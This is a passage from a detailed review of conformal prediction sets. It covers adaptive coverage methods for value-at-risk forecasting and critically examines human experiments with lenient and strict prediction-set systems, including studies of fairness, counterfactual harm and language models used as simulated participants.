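after T days. The working rate can't fall far below zero, because at that point the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss. With the numbers above, its lowest possible value is −0.0045, so the number of misses can exceed the expected number by at most 0.1045/0.005, or about 21. Over a year of 250 trading days, that allows up to 45 misses instead of 25, so coverage could be as low as 82%. Over 1,000 days, coverage must be at least 88%.

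This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so misses can still cluster at the start of a crisis. Suppose errors suddenly double, as in the earlier example, while the calibration errors still come from calm days. The working rate would take about 70 trading days to fall from 0.10 to 0.02, and the intervals would miss on about a third of those days. After the crisis, the rate would take at least 160 days to climb back, because each hit adds only 0.0005, and the intervals would be too wide throughout that time.

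A larger γ makes the method react faster but less stable. At γ = 0.05, three misses in a row push the working rate below zero, and the next forecast interval includes every possible return. Analysts can also reduce the delay by dropping old calibration days or by dividing each error by a forecast of that day's volatility.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of four stocks, using a standard volatility model and a 90% target. They measured coverage over a moving window of 500 trading days, or about two years. Coverage stayed close to 90% with the adaptive method but swung above and below the target with a fixed error rate. Because the window is so long, a few weeks of poor coverage during a crash could barely affect the average.

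Conformal prediction suits value at risk because value at risk already specifies how often losses may exceed a limit. Dean Fantazzini tested four adaptive algorithms on about 4,000 crypto-assets in *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Computing Market Risk Measures* (2024). Two gave accurate limits at every risk level he examined. The other two did well for the most extreme losses but were too cautious at less extreme levels. Conventional volatility models had trouble with abrupt changes in the data and sometimes failed to produce estimates. Crypto-assets are a hard test of adaptation, but many have short price histories, and the results don't establish how the algorithms would perform for a bank's portfolio.

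The settings also need care at the strict levels common in risk management. Suppose a bank wants a limit that losses exceed on only 1% of days and keeps γ at 0.005. Three exceedances in quick succession would push the working rate below zero, making the limit infinite. Each day without an exceedance then adds only 0.00005 to the rate, so the limit would stay infinite for about 97 trading days. Coverage would be perfect during that time, but risk managers would have no usable limit.

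Adaptive methods also depend on finding out quickly whether the last interval contained the actual outcome. An analyst knows a fund's daily return at the end of the day, but a lender who predicts whether borrowers will repay five-year loans may wait years for the outcomes, and by then the economy that produced the calibration data may have changed.

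## Experiments where people may accept or ignore the set

Tests on past data leave out the person who reads the set and decides. In 2022 researchers began testing sets with people, paying members of the public to label photographs, sentences and sound recordings with a model's help. The tasks needed no expertise. The experiments below used lenient systems, in which the participant sees the set but may choose any answer, rather than strict systems, which require an answer from the set.

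### A small first study

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, recruited 30 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each labelled the same 18 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. Half saw the model's most likely answer beside each image, and the other half saw a conformal set with a 90% coverage target. Both groups labelled 76% of the images correctly, but the group with sets rated their trust in the model at 8.0 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the other group, and found its predictions more useful.

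With 15 people per group, the study could have detected only a large difference in accuracy. The researchers chose the images by hand. For six of the 18, the model's top answer was wrong but the set contained the right one. The sets seem to have contained the right answer for all 18 images, whereas sets with 90% coverage should miss it for about two. The people with sets trusted the model more but did no better, even though the choice of images favoured them.

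In a second test, 60 people labelled 15 images using either ordinary conformal sets or sets from a system that leaves some images to the person without any suggestion, which makes its sets for the rest shorter. On 12 of the images, both kinds of set contained the right answer. People with the shorter sets labelled 88% of these correctly, compared with 81% for people with the ordinary sets, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

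On the other three images, the ordinary sets contained only wrong labels, and people chose one of them 93% of the time. Judging from its overall scores, the group that saw no suggestions got about 28% of these images right, so the misleading sets probably led some people to miss answers they would otherwise have found. But the sets missed the true label on 3 of 15 images, twice the rate a 90% target allows, so the test exaggerates how often this would happen.

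### Sets against lists of three

The 2024 trial by Cresswell and colleagues was larger and avoided hand-picked cases. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of the three tasks described earlier (recognising objects, emotions or types of names). For each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set with nearly the same coverage as the three-label lists. The tasks had 10 or 20 possible answers, and the screen always showed all of them.

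After 20 practice cases, each person labelled 50 comments, 50 sentences or 100 photographs. Each photograph appeared for only 0.22 seconds, to make the task harder. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and saw the correct answer after each response.

One comment in the emotion task read "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you." The set contained admiration, approval and optimism, and the correct label was optimism. Above the suggestions, the screen read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". This wording presents the average coverage as the probability for this one comment, a misreading that also appears in medical papers. Participants saw the same percentage whether the set had one label or several.

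Conformal sets led to higher accuracy than top-3 lists in all three tasks. The table gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread between individuals. A *d* of 0.5 means the average person in the better group did better than about 69% of the other group.

| Comparison | Objects | Emotions | Names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-3 list over no help | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
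| Conformal set over no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conformal set over top-3 list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the 0.3 for objects. In the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time and people with lists 55.4%, a difference of about two correct answers out of 50.

People with sets were much faster than both other groups in the task with names. In the other two tasks, the differences in speed were small enough to be due to chance, and people without help had the shortest average time in the emotion task. A set leaves people fewer candidates to consider, but it also gives them more to read.

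The sets were shorter than the lists on average, and their length varied with the difficulty of the case. The trial can't separate the effects of these two differences. It also had no group that saw only the model's top answer, so it can't show whether a set is better than a single suggestion.

### Where the gain came from

People gained most from conformal sets when the set had a single label. People without help also found these cases easiest, so roughly the same cases were hard for the model and the participants.

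The researchers recruited another 150 people for two follow-up experiments that they had not preregistered. In the first, 50 people did the emotion task with sets from the same model but with less careful settings. The average set grew from 2.49 labels to 2.77, largely because fewer sets had only one label, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. That drop of 2.2 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.8, so it could easily be chance. For sets of a given size, people did about equally well in both versions.

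The second follow-up replaced the model in the object task with a weaker one, whose top answer was right for 61% of the images instead of 83%. Coverage fell by a similar amount for lists and sets. The better model improved people's accuracy far more when they saw sets than lists. It produced many more singletons, while the lists stayed at three labels.

Participants with conformal sets chose an answer from the set about as often as the stated coverage would suggest. They did so 95% of the time for objects (94% stated coverage), 92% for emotions (92%) and 99% for names (98%). People with top-3 lists chose from them slightly more often for objects (97%) and emotions (94%), and about as often for names (99%). Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying size of conformal sets may give people a better idea of when to trust them.

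But a match on average does not mean that people rejected the sets at the right times. The match may also depend on the feedback after each answer, which let participants learn how often the sets contained the right answer. Doctors seldom learn the true diagnosis so quickly. Choosing within the set was the bigger problem. In the emotion task, people chose from the set 92% of the time but were right only 59% of the time, so at least 33% of their answers were wrong labels from inside the set.

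The model alone was more accurate than the people given its predictions in two of the three tasks. In the emotion task, its top answer was right 67% of the time, eight points more than people with conformal sets. Its developers had trained it on comments from the same collection, so it could learn how the annotators used labels such as "approval" and "admiration", while the participants had only a short introduction and 20 practice cases. In the task with names, the model was right 91% of the time, more than any group of participants.

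The exception was the object task, which used photographs of household items taken from deliberately awkward angles. All three groups beat the model on this task, even with less than a quarter of a second to look. The model's accuracy also varied much more between kinds of object than people's did. It was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people with sets tended to do worse on these objects than people without help. On some objects that the model recognised well, such as candles and sandals, people with sets did better than both the model and people without help.

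### A thousand possible labels

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results on a harder task. In their preregistered experiment, 600 people each labelled 16 images, choosing from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. One group saw no predictions, a second saw the model's top answer with its confidence, and a third saw the ten most likely answers with a confidence for each. The fourth saw a conformal set with a 95% coverage target, which listed the most likely labels first, without confidence numbers. Everyone could search the full list of labels, look at an example image for each and take as long as they liked.

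Four of each person's 16 images were ordinary. The researchers had corrupted the other 12 with heavy blur or artificial snow or frost to imitate a distribution shift.

Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal sets. All three kinds of help were clearly useful, but the gap between sets and the top-10 list amounts to about a third of an image per person. The average hides larger differences between kinds of image, which went in opposite directions:

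| Kind of image | Average set size | Top answer | Top-10 list | Conformal set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

An image counted as easy if the model gave the true label a fairly high probability, and as hard if it did not. The model's top answer was therefore right for every easy image in the experiment but for only one of the 20 hard corrupted ones. People who saw a single correct answer with a confidence number usually accepted it. People with sets had to find the same answer among an average of 17 labels, and they missed it about a fifth of the time.

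The overall ranking of the displays therefore depends on the proportion of hard images, and the researchers used equal numbers of easy and hard ones. On the corrupted images, sets did about 10 points worse than the top answer when the image was easy and about 19 points better when it was hard. With these figures, sets do better overall only if more than about a third of the images are hard.

The choice of images also favored the sets. Sets for images with these five corruptions generally contained the right label only about 80% of the time, because the corruption breaks exchangeability. Sets for the corrupted images in the experiment contained it 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say the sets' advantage may depend on coverage staying high.

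On ordinary images, people with sets and the model alone were both right 73% of the time. On corrupted images, people with sets were right 63% of the time and the model 52%. As in the object task, people improved on the model's predictions mainly when the images were unusual.

### How people said they used the sets

After the last image, Zhang and colleagues asked participants to describe their strategies. Among those with conformal sets, about 39% said they looked at the predictions first and then judged them by eye. About 23% said they formed their own view first and then checked it against the set. Hullman and colleagues later turned these two habits into the formal strategies described earlier. Another 10% said they consulted the set only when they had no idea what the image showed, and about 1% said they ignored it.

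People's answers are better evidence of how they used the predictions than their recollections. About 90% of the people with sets took all of their answers for ordinary images from the set. For the 12 corrupted images, 48% still did so, which means the freedom to choose another label made no difference to them. Only 25% of people with top-10 lists and 3% of those with a single answer relied entirely on the predictions for corrupted images. Relying on the sets may have been reasonable, because they nearly always contained the right label and searching 1,000 labels takes effort.

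When people answered wrongly, the display often included the right label. For hard ordinary images, it did so for 60% of the wrong answers from people with sets and 80% of those from people with top-10 lists.

Predictions could also bring wrong answers closer to the truth. The researchers measured how many steps separated the chosen label from the true one in a category tree, where a minivan is close to other cars and far from a bird. For hard ordinary images with smaller sets, the average distance was 1.5 steps for people with sets, 1.8 for people with either of the other displays and 2.4 for people without help. Part of this difference comes from correct answers, which count as zero steps.

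The researchers also asked how much participants would pay to have the same display for another 16 images. The averages were $1.84 for the top-10 list, $1.78 for sets and $1.70 for the top answer, which are too close together to rank. Each amount was about twice what people had earned from the display, since the displays had raised the average bonus by only $0.86 to $0.98. Sets brought the largest gain, but people did not value them more. In the 2022 study, people rated sets higher than single answers, but sets did not improve their accuracy. In both studies, people's opinions of a display were a poor guide to whether it had helped.

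### Why the two trials disagree

Both trials found that sets are better than no help, at least on average, but their results differ on whether sets are better than simpler displays. Several differences in design could explain this.

| | Cresswell and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible answers | 10 or 20 | 1,000 |
| Alternatives to the set | Three labels without confidence numbers | One or ten labels with confidence numbers |
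| Average set size | 1.7 to 2.5, depending on the task | 2.6 to 91, depending on the kind of image |
| Order of labels in the set | Fixed | Most likely first |
| Time to look | 0.22 seconds for photographs, unlimited for text | Unlimited |
| Choice of cases | Random | 80 selected images, half of them corrupted |

The most important difference between the two trials is probably the confidence numbers. In the first trial, only the conformal set showed people how hard a case was, and they used that information. In the second, people given the top answer could read the model's confidence directly. The sets did best on hard images, where the model gave the right label little weight and its top answer was usually wrong.

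The number of possible answers limits how long a set can be. In a task with 10 emotions, a poor set has perhaps five labels, which the reader can compare at a glance. With 1,000 labels, a set can contain 50 or 90. A long set can still save effort if the alternative is to search the whole list. This would explain why sets of about 30 labels nearly doubled the accuracy of people labelling hard corrupted images, from 23.6% without help to 45.1%.

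Viewing time is a weaker explanation because only the object task in the first trial had a time limit, and conformal sets also beat lists in the two tasks without one.

How a trial selects its cases affects how well its results apply to ordinary use. The first trial drew its cases at random from the population used for calibration, so set sizes occurred in their natural proportions. The second had to oversample long sets to study them. Of 25,000 ordinary ImageNet images that Zhang and colleagues held back, about 56% had sets with at most one label. A one-label set gives the same suggestion as the model's top answer, without the confidence number. In everyday use with a good model, most people would therefore see little difference between the displays most of the time.

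A fairer experiment would compare conformal sets with a short list with calibrated probabilities, on randomly chosen cases. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the sets with recalibrated confidence numbers in future work. This comparison matters for the telehealth doctor, whose service could show either format.

All of these experiments also used models designed between 2016 and 2021, and current models would make fewer mistakes on the same tasks. With a better model, more of the sets would contain only one answer. People with conformal sets would then do better, judging by the follow-up with two image models, but they would also have less to add to the model's own answer.

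### Long sets and hard cases

Zhang and colleagues suggest that long sets reduce accuracy because they are tiring to read (cognitive load). Their results for hard ordinary images fit this explanation. People were right 74.2% of the time with sets averaging 8 labels and 52.8% with sets averaging about 51.

But the model produces larger sets for difficult cases, and people do worse on those cases with or without a set. In the 2024 trial with three tasks, participants who had no help were slower and less accurate on the cases for which the model produced larger sets. A drop in accuracy as sets get larger therefore reflects both the effect of the set and the difficulty of the image.

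Comparing raw accuracy can be misleading, as the hard corrupted images show. People with sets got 51.1% right when the sets were larger (91 labels) and 45.1% when they were smaller (30 labels), and Zhang and colleagues conclude that size made little difference for corrupted images. However, people without help got 52.2% of the images with larger sets right and only 23.6% of those with smaller sets, so the images with larger sets were much easier for people. Compared with no help, the sets of 30 labels added about 21 points and the sets of 91 labels added nothing. Each group contained only 10 images, so this could partly reflect which images the researchers picked.

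To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to show different people sets of different lengths for the same cases. Babbar and colleagues did this with 12 images, and Cresswell and colleagues did something close to it in the emotion task. Accuracy was higher with shorter sets in both studies, by 7 and 2 points respectively, but neither difference was statistically significant. None of these experiments measured mental effort directly. The evidence that shorter sets help people is fairly consistent, but weaker than researchers usually suggest.

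### Unequal gains between groups

A set that helps on average may still help more with some kinds of cases than others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, in a second preregistered experiment with another 600 people. Participants identified people's occupations from photographs or short biographies, or the emotion in an actor's voice. The researchers grouped the photographs by the subject's apparent age, and the biographies and recordings by the gender of the person described or speaking.

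Some participants had no help. Others saw conformal sets with either one threshold for everyone or a separate threshold for each group, which is the standard way to equalise coverage across groups. Still others saw sets from a non-conformal method, described below. All the sets aimed for 90% coverage.

For each group, the researchers estimated how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer compared with no help. They then divided the largest estimate by the smallest, so a result of 1 means that all groups gained equally.

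| Task | Threshold | Gap in coverage (points) | Gap in average set size (labels) | Largest gain divided by smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupations in photographs | One for all | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Separate | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Occupations in biographies | One for all | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Separate | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Emotions in recordings | One for all | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
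| | Separate | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

Separate thresholds made coverage more equal across groups but the gains less equal in all three tasks. According to the researchers, this happens because separate thresholds lengthen the sets for the group that is harder for the model and shorten them for the easier group, as in the earlier example of routine and rare complaints. People do better with short sets, so the easier group benefits more.

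The model was most accurate on photographs of younger people. With separate thresholds, the sets multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.37 for photographs of younger people and by 0.91 for those of older people. If unaided participants were right half the time on both groups, the sets would change their accuracy to about 58% for the younger group and 48% for the older one. The apparent harm to the older group could be due to chance, because only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs showed older people, so there were only about 160 answers about them for each kind of help.

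The comparison also relies on the ratio of the largest gain to the smallest. This ratio can never be below 1, so random variation alone pushes it upwards, especially with four age groups. The researchers report the ratio descriptively and do not test whether the two kinds of set differ significantly. Their best evidence is that the results agree across the three tasks.

It is less certain that set size causes the inequality. The non-conformal method includes every label above a single probability cut-off, which the researchers chose to give the required coverage. In the biographies, the average size of its sets differed by only 0.01 labels between women and men, yet the ratio of gains was 1.34, as high as with separate thresholds. In the photographs, its gap in size was larger than with a single conformal threshold, but the ratio of gains was smaller. Across all the tasks and methods, Cresswell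 and colleagues found that the gap in gains rose with the gap in set size and showed no clear relation to the gap in coverage. They recommend that designers equalise set size or the share of single-label sets instead of coverage, but none of their participants saw sets designed that way. Designers could also equalise sizes by adding labels to the easier group's sets without helping anyone.

If doctors behave like these participants, following the advice to calibrate separately for groups, such as patients with rare complaints, would give them longer and less useful sets for those patients. But every mistake counted equally in the experiment, and most people can recognise a sad voice without a suggestion. A doctor who would never think of a rare disease may need to see it even on a long list, so coverage may matter more for that doctor than it did for these participants.

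The experiment also supports the earlier finding that sets help people. With a single threshold, the sets raised the estimated odds of a correct answer for all eight groups across three new tasks, though not every increase was statistically significant.

### Simulated participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and some later work simulates the participants instead. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) uses two simulated decision makers. One always recognises the right answer if it is in the set, so its accuracy equals the set's coverage. The other picks a label from the set at random, so longer sets reduce its accuracy. Real people fall somewhere between the two. In the emotion task, people chose the right label 59% of the time, although the sets contained it 92% of the time.

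Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, used language models in place of human participants. They gave a model the same kind of case, prediction set and coverage statement that the participants had seen, and measured how much the set improved its answers. Repeating the experiment on unequal gains with a model gave the same ordering as with people in all three tasks, with separate thresholds producing more unequal gains than a single threshold. The figures below show by what percentage the largest gain exceeded the smallest.

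| Task | People, one threshold | People, separate thresholds | Language model, one threshold | Language model, separate thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupations in photographs | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Occupations in biographies | 12% | 33% | 7% | 8% |
| Emotions in recordings | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

The language models' results match the human results in ordering but not in size, and the difference for biographies is negligible. Agreement in direction on all three comparisons modestly supports using language models as substitutes for people, since guessing would produce it one time in eight. Liu and colleagues propose their method as a cheap way to decide which designs are worth testing with people. It cost as little as $1 for 60,000 answers, while each of the two earlier human experiments cost about £1,500 for 30,000 to 42,500 answers.

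They used it to compare five ways of building sets, and added a fourth task, predicting income brackets from census-type records grouped by race. In every task, methods with more equal coverage tended to produce less equal gains, and methods with more equal set sizes tended to produce more equal gains. The best compromise was to calibrate separately for clusters of similarly difficult labels, ignoring the person's group, which gave fairly equal gains while remaining useful. Separate thresholds for each group never gave the most equal gains, but on the biographies they were among the methods that improved overall accuracy most, so a designer may have to choose between larger gains and more equal ones.

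Liu and colleagues consider it an advantage that language models do not get tired. This is also a limitation for questions about set size, because one reason to prefer short sets is that people tire of reading long ones.

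## Experiments where people must choose from within the set

A lenient system leaves people to judge when the set is wrong, and participants in the experiments above showed little sign that they could do this reliably. A strict system removes that judgement by offering only the labels in the set, so a telehealth doctor who gets {naevus, melanoma} has to record one of the two and can't answer basal cell carcinoma. Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany have proposed and tested most strict systems. They argue that good results with these systems don't depend on a person's sense of when to trust the model.

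### Coverage against difficulty

If the set leaves out the right answer, a person using a strict system is certain to be wrong. If the set contains it, the person still has to pick it out. So

accuracy = coverage × chance of picking the right answer from a set that contains it.

Higher coverage means longer sets, which make picking harder. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Coverage | Chance of a right pick from a set that contains the answer | Accuracy |
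| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 80% | 78% |
| 90% | 92% | 83% |
| 80% | 97% | 78% |

An intermediate level of coverage is best when people must choose from within the set. The best error rate, α, depends on the people as well as the model, since someone who picks well from long sets can work with higher coverage. The designer therefore searches for the α that makes people most accurate instead of using the conventional 90% coverage.

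When the prediction set has one label, the person can only confirm the model's answer. When the set is empty, the system lets the person choose from all the labels, because an empty set cannot contain the correct one.

### The study with 2,751 people

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested the idea on 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as chair, dog and truck. The photographs had enough visual noise that people sometimes failed to recognise the object. VGG-19, an image network designed in 2014, supplied the scores, and 120 of the photographs were used for calibration.

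The 2,751 participants, recruited through Prolific, gave 194,407 answers. Together they saw 19,200 combinations of photograph and set, with 16 sets per photograph, one for each possible length. The study can therefore separate the effect of a set's length from the difficulty of the photograph, which the experiments with lenient systems could not do well.

In the strict version, the question listed only the labels in the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option, which let people pick a label outside the set. People choosing from all 16 labels were right 76.0% of the time, and the network alone was right 84.8% of the time. People were more accurate with the strict version than with the lenient one at every competitive value of α. At high values of α, accuracy in both versions converged on that of people without help, because many sets were empty and people could then choose freely.

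Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez plot accuracy against α but do not give the peak value. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) simulated people choosing from sets built with the same network and photographs, and accuracy at the best α was about 92%. The simulated people were more accurate than the real ones, so the real peak was lower. The Max Planck group calls the outcome complementarity, meaning that a person with the system is more accurate than either the person or the model alone.

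Requiring people to choose from within the set can improve their accuracy because it stops them from rejecting sets that contain the right label. Suppose the sets contain the right label for 960 of 1,000 photographs, and people could name the right label for half of the other 40. Letting people choose outside the set then adds at most 20 right answers. If they also leave the set on 50 photographs where it contains the right label, and would have got 45 of those right by staying, they have a net loss of at least 25 right answers. The freedom to leave the set helps only if people can spot the few bad sets while rarely rejecting good ones.

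Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez offer a similar explanation, but their evidence for it is weaker. In the lenient version, people found the right label outside a set that lacked it less often than they chose a wrong label when the set contained the right one. The second count, however, includes people who chose a wrong label from inside the set, which the strict version also allows. Directly comparing people's accuracy with the two versions gives better evidence. Part of the strict version's advantage also comes from sets with only one label, where people must accept the choice of a network that is more accurate than they are.

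### Finding the best error rate

To find the best α quickly, the researchers assume that people find it easier to choose correctly from a smaller set, as long as it still contains the right answer. They call this assumption monotonicity, and it has two versions.

The weaker version is that, on average across many people, accuracy is at least as high with a shorter set as with a longer one that includes all the same labels. To check this, the researchers sorted the photographs into five levels of difficulty and the participants into two levels of skill. People were more accurate with shorter sets except on the easy photographs, where they were nearly always right whatever the length. The researchers averaged over groups of photographs because there were too few answers to test each photograph separately.

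Under the stronger version, a person who would pick the right label for a photograph from a long set would also pick it from any shorter set that contains it. No experiment can confirm this, because a person can see a photograph for the first time with only one set.

With 120 calibration cases there are 120 possible thresholds. An ordinary search would try each one on different cases and see which works best. The stronger assumption lets one answer count for many thresholds:

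1. Show the person a set built with the middle threshold.
2. If they pick the right label, they would also have done so from every shorter set that contains it, and would have failed with every set that doesn't.
3. If they pick a wrong label although the right one was there, they would also have failed with every longer set.
4. If the right label was missing, every shorter set would have failed too.

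Each answer determines the outcome for at least half of the remaining thresholds, so about seven answers give as much information as testing all 120 thresholds separately. The researchers measure regret, the number of right answers lost by searching for the best α instead of using it from the start. Their upper bound on regret grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of thresholds, instead of the square root of the number itself. For 120 thresholds, those factors are about 2 and 11.

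In simulated searches using the participants' real answers, the methods that relied on the assumption lost the fewest right answers. The researchers then violated the assumption by shuffling right and wrong answers among the sets for each photograph. Even when they did this for every photograph, the α the search chose gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best available. So the search tolerates a wrong assumption fairly well, at least on this task.

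The method needs the correct answer after each attempt. A dermatology service would have to run the search on old photographs with confirmed diagnoses before it opened, because it would learn new patients' diagnoses too slowly.

### People who would have been right without the system

A system can raise average accuracy and still cause some errors. Suppose doctors diagnose 760 of 1,000 patients correctly on their own and 880 with a strict system. The gain of 120 could be 150 patients who are diagnosed correctly only with the system, minus 30 who are diagnosed correctly only without it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines counterfactual harm as the share of cases in which a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. In this example, it is 3%.

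If the stronger version of monotonicity holds, a set harms someone only when it omits a right answer they would have given alone. A designer can therefore measure harm before anyone uses the system, by collecting people's unaided answers and counting how often they chose a correct label that the set omits.

The capping method uses this count in a conformal calculation. For each threshold, it counts the harmed cases among *n* calibration cases and accepts the threshold only if

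(harmed cases + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the cap.

With a cap of 1%, up to nine of 1,000 calibration cases may be harmed. With 120 cases, none may be, and with fewer than 99, every set must list all the labels to guarantee the cap. As with coverage, the cap holds on average over cases and calibration samples.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on the same noisy photographs, with five networks whose accuracy on the hardest images ranged from 69% to 85%. Every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. On the hardest images, capping harm at 1% ruled out the most accurate systems. On two easier versions of the images, there was almost no conflict between maximizing accuracy and limiting harm. The most accurate systems probably caused little harm. In the simulation by De Toni and colleagues, the best conformal sets omitted the right label for about 4% of the hardest of these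 images, and harm cannot exceed that share if the assumption holds.

That condition matters for medicine. If only the weaker, testable version holds, the data give a range for the harm instead of a single figure. The lower end is the count described above. The upper end adds every case in which the person was wrong without help but the set contains the right answer. For VGG-19 on the hardest images, the upper end was about 23% at every threshold, roughly the share of images that people got wrong without help. No threshold could therefore guarantee harm of 1% or less in that case. Straitouri and colleagues advise caution in relying on the stronger assumption when the stakes are high.

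The measure also counts all errors equally, although wrongly excluding melanoma is far worse than wrongly excluding benign keratosis. And because it is an average, it could hide harm that falls mostly on patients with rare conditions, whose sets are the most likely to omit the right diagnosis.

### Why conformal sets are not the best sets

With the usual scores, a conformal set always consists of the model's most likely labels, up to some cut-off. De Toni and colleagues show that this can be the wrong set for the person choosing. In their example, the model gives labels A, B and C accurate probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The person never confuses B with C, but when the truth is A they are equally likely to name any of the three, and when it is B or C they wrongly say A 40% of the time.

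| Set | Conformal prediction can produce it | Person's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {A} | Yes | 40% |
| {A, B} | Yes | 41% |
| {A, B, C} | Yes | 49% |
| {B, C} | No | 60% |

The last set gives the highest accuracy because it leaves out A, the label that causes the confusion. When the truth is B or C, the person now always picks correctly. But A is also the most likely answer, and every case of A ends in an error, so coverage is 60%. If A were a dangerous disease, a doctor would have good reason to refuse this set despite its accuracy.

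Finding the best set is also NP-hard, so no method can find it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. To see why, suppose all labels are equally likely, and draw a link between any two labels that the person never confuses. The best set is then the largest group of labels in which every pair is linked, and finding such a group in a large network is a known NP-hard problem. Even getting reasonably close to the best set is hard in general. With 16 labels, a computer can check all 65,535 possible sets, but with 1,000 labels there are too many to check.

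De Toni and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm that builds a set one label at a time. For each *k*, it considers only the model's *k* most likely labels and repeatedly adds whichever one most improves the person's estimated accuracy. It keeps the best set it finds across all values of *k*. The conformal set is among those it considers, so the set it keeps has at least as high an estimated accuracy.

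The researchers compared the two on the noisy photographs, with simulated people whose mistakes followed the pattern of real people's unaided answers:

| Noise level | Network alone | Simulated person alone | With conformal sets | With greedy sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 89.5% | 85.9% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 85.7% | 77.1% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
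| 125 | 79.2% | 60.3% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The greedy sets matched the best possible ones, which the researchers found by checking every set, but they gained at most 1.4 points over conformal sets. Gains were larger on artificial data with many labels and poor simulated decision makers, with accuracy rising from 57% to 67% in one test with 50 labels. The comparison favours conformal sets because the researchers gave them the α that worked best on the test images, but it also favours the greedy sets because the algorithm used the exact model that generated the simulated people's choices.

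The algorithm lacks much of what makes conformal prediction attractive, because it has no coverage guarantee and needs both calibrated probabilities and a record of which labels people confuse. Its gain on photographs is about one point, so most designers would probably keep the simpler method.

### Several people choosing from the same set

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) extends strict systems to groups. Each person first gives an unaided answer. An algorithm uses these answers and a record of each person's past mistakes to work out which label in the conformal set the group most supports. It keeps the people whose first answers point clearly to that label. They choose again, this time from within the set, and the majority choice becomes the final answer.

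The researchers simulated this with five people per image, using real answers to CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories. One person alone was right about 95.2% of the time. The weakest of three networks was right 92.7% of the time, and one person using a strict system with that network reached 96.6%. With the same network, the best earlier method of combining several people's answers with the network reached 97.2%, and the new method reached 98.5%.

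In the simulation, a vote among five people scored about two points higher than one person with a set. The simulation assumes that people err independently, which would exaggerate the value of a vote if they all struggle with the same blurred photographs. Paat and Shen also set coverage very close to 100%, and in one series of tests the sets averaged roughly four to six of the ten labels. At that setting the system almost never excludes the right answer, but it doesn't narrow the choice very much.

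### Objections to barring answers

The papers call their participants experts, but the people in the main study were members of the public naming everyday objects. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that results from one task on one set of images may not generalise. They call for studies with professionals such as doctors, but add that these would be expensive, since theirs cost £7,150 without any professionals. Evidence on professionals is still missing, and a dermatologist who knows more than the model about some lesions may lose more from being restricted to the set than a member of the public identifying a blurred truck.

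A later experiment, reported in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), tested the idea on a different kind of task, again outside medicine and finance. 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. An AI agent narrowed the actions available at each step, and the person chose from what remained. Players with this help did about 30% better than players without it and over 2% better than the agent alone. Most of the improvement came from the agent, which did far better alone than unaided players did.

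Responsibility for errors is harder to settle by experiment. If a strict system leaves out melanoma, a doctor who suspects melanoma has to record something else. The researchers compare their systems to aircraft controls that prevent pilots from taking certain actions. The comparison is imperfect, because aircraft controls are meant to block only dangerous actions, while a conformal set leaves out the right answer at a planned rate. A harm cap limits the number of such cases but doesn't settle who is responsible for them. With a 1% cap, a service that sees 10,000 patients a year could misdiagnose 100 whom its doctors would have diagnosed correctly without the system.

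A related problem is that a strict system lets the doctor use private information only to choose among the labels in the set. If the set is {naevus} and the patient says the mole has doubled in size, the doctor can't use that fact to choose another label. The photograph study can't show how much harm this would do, because its participants and the network saw the same images.

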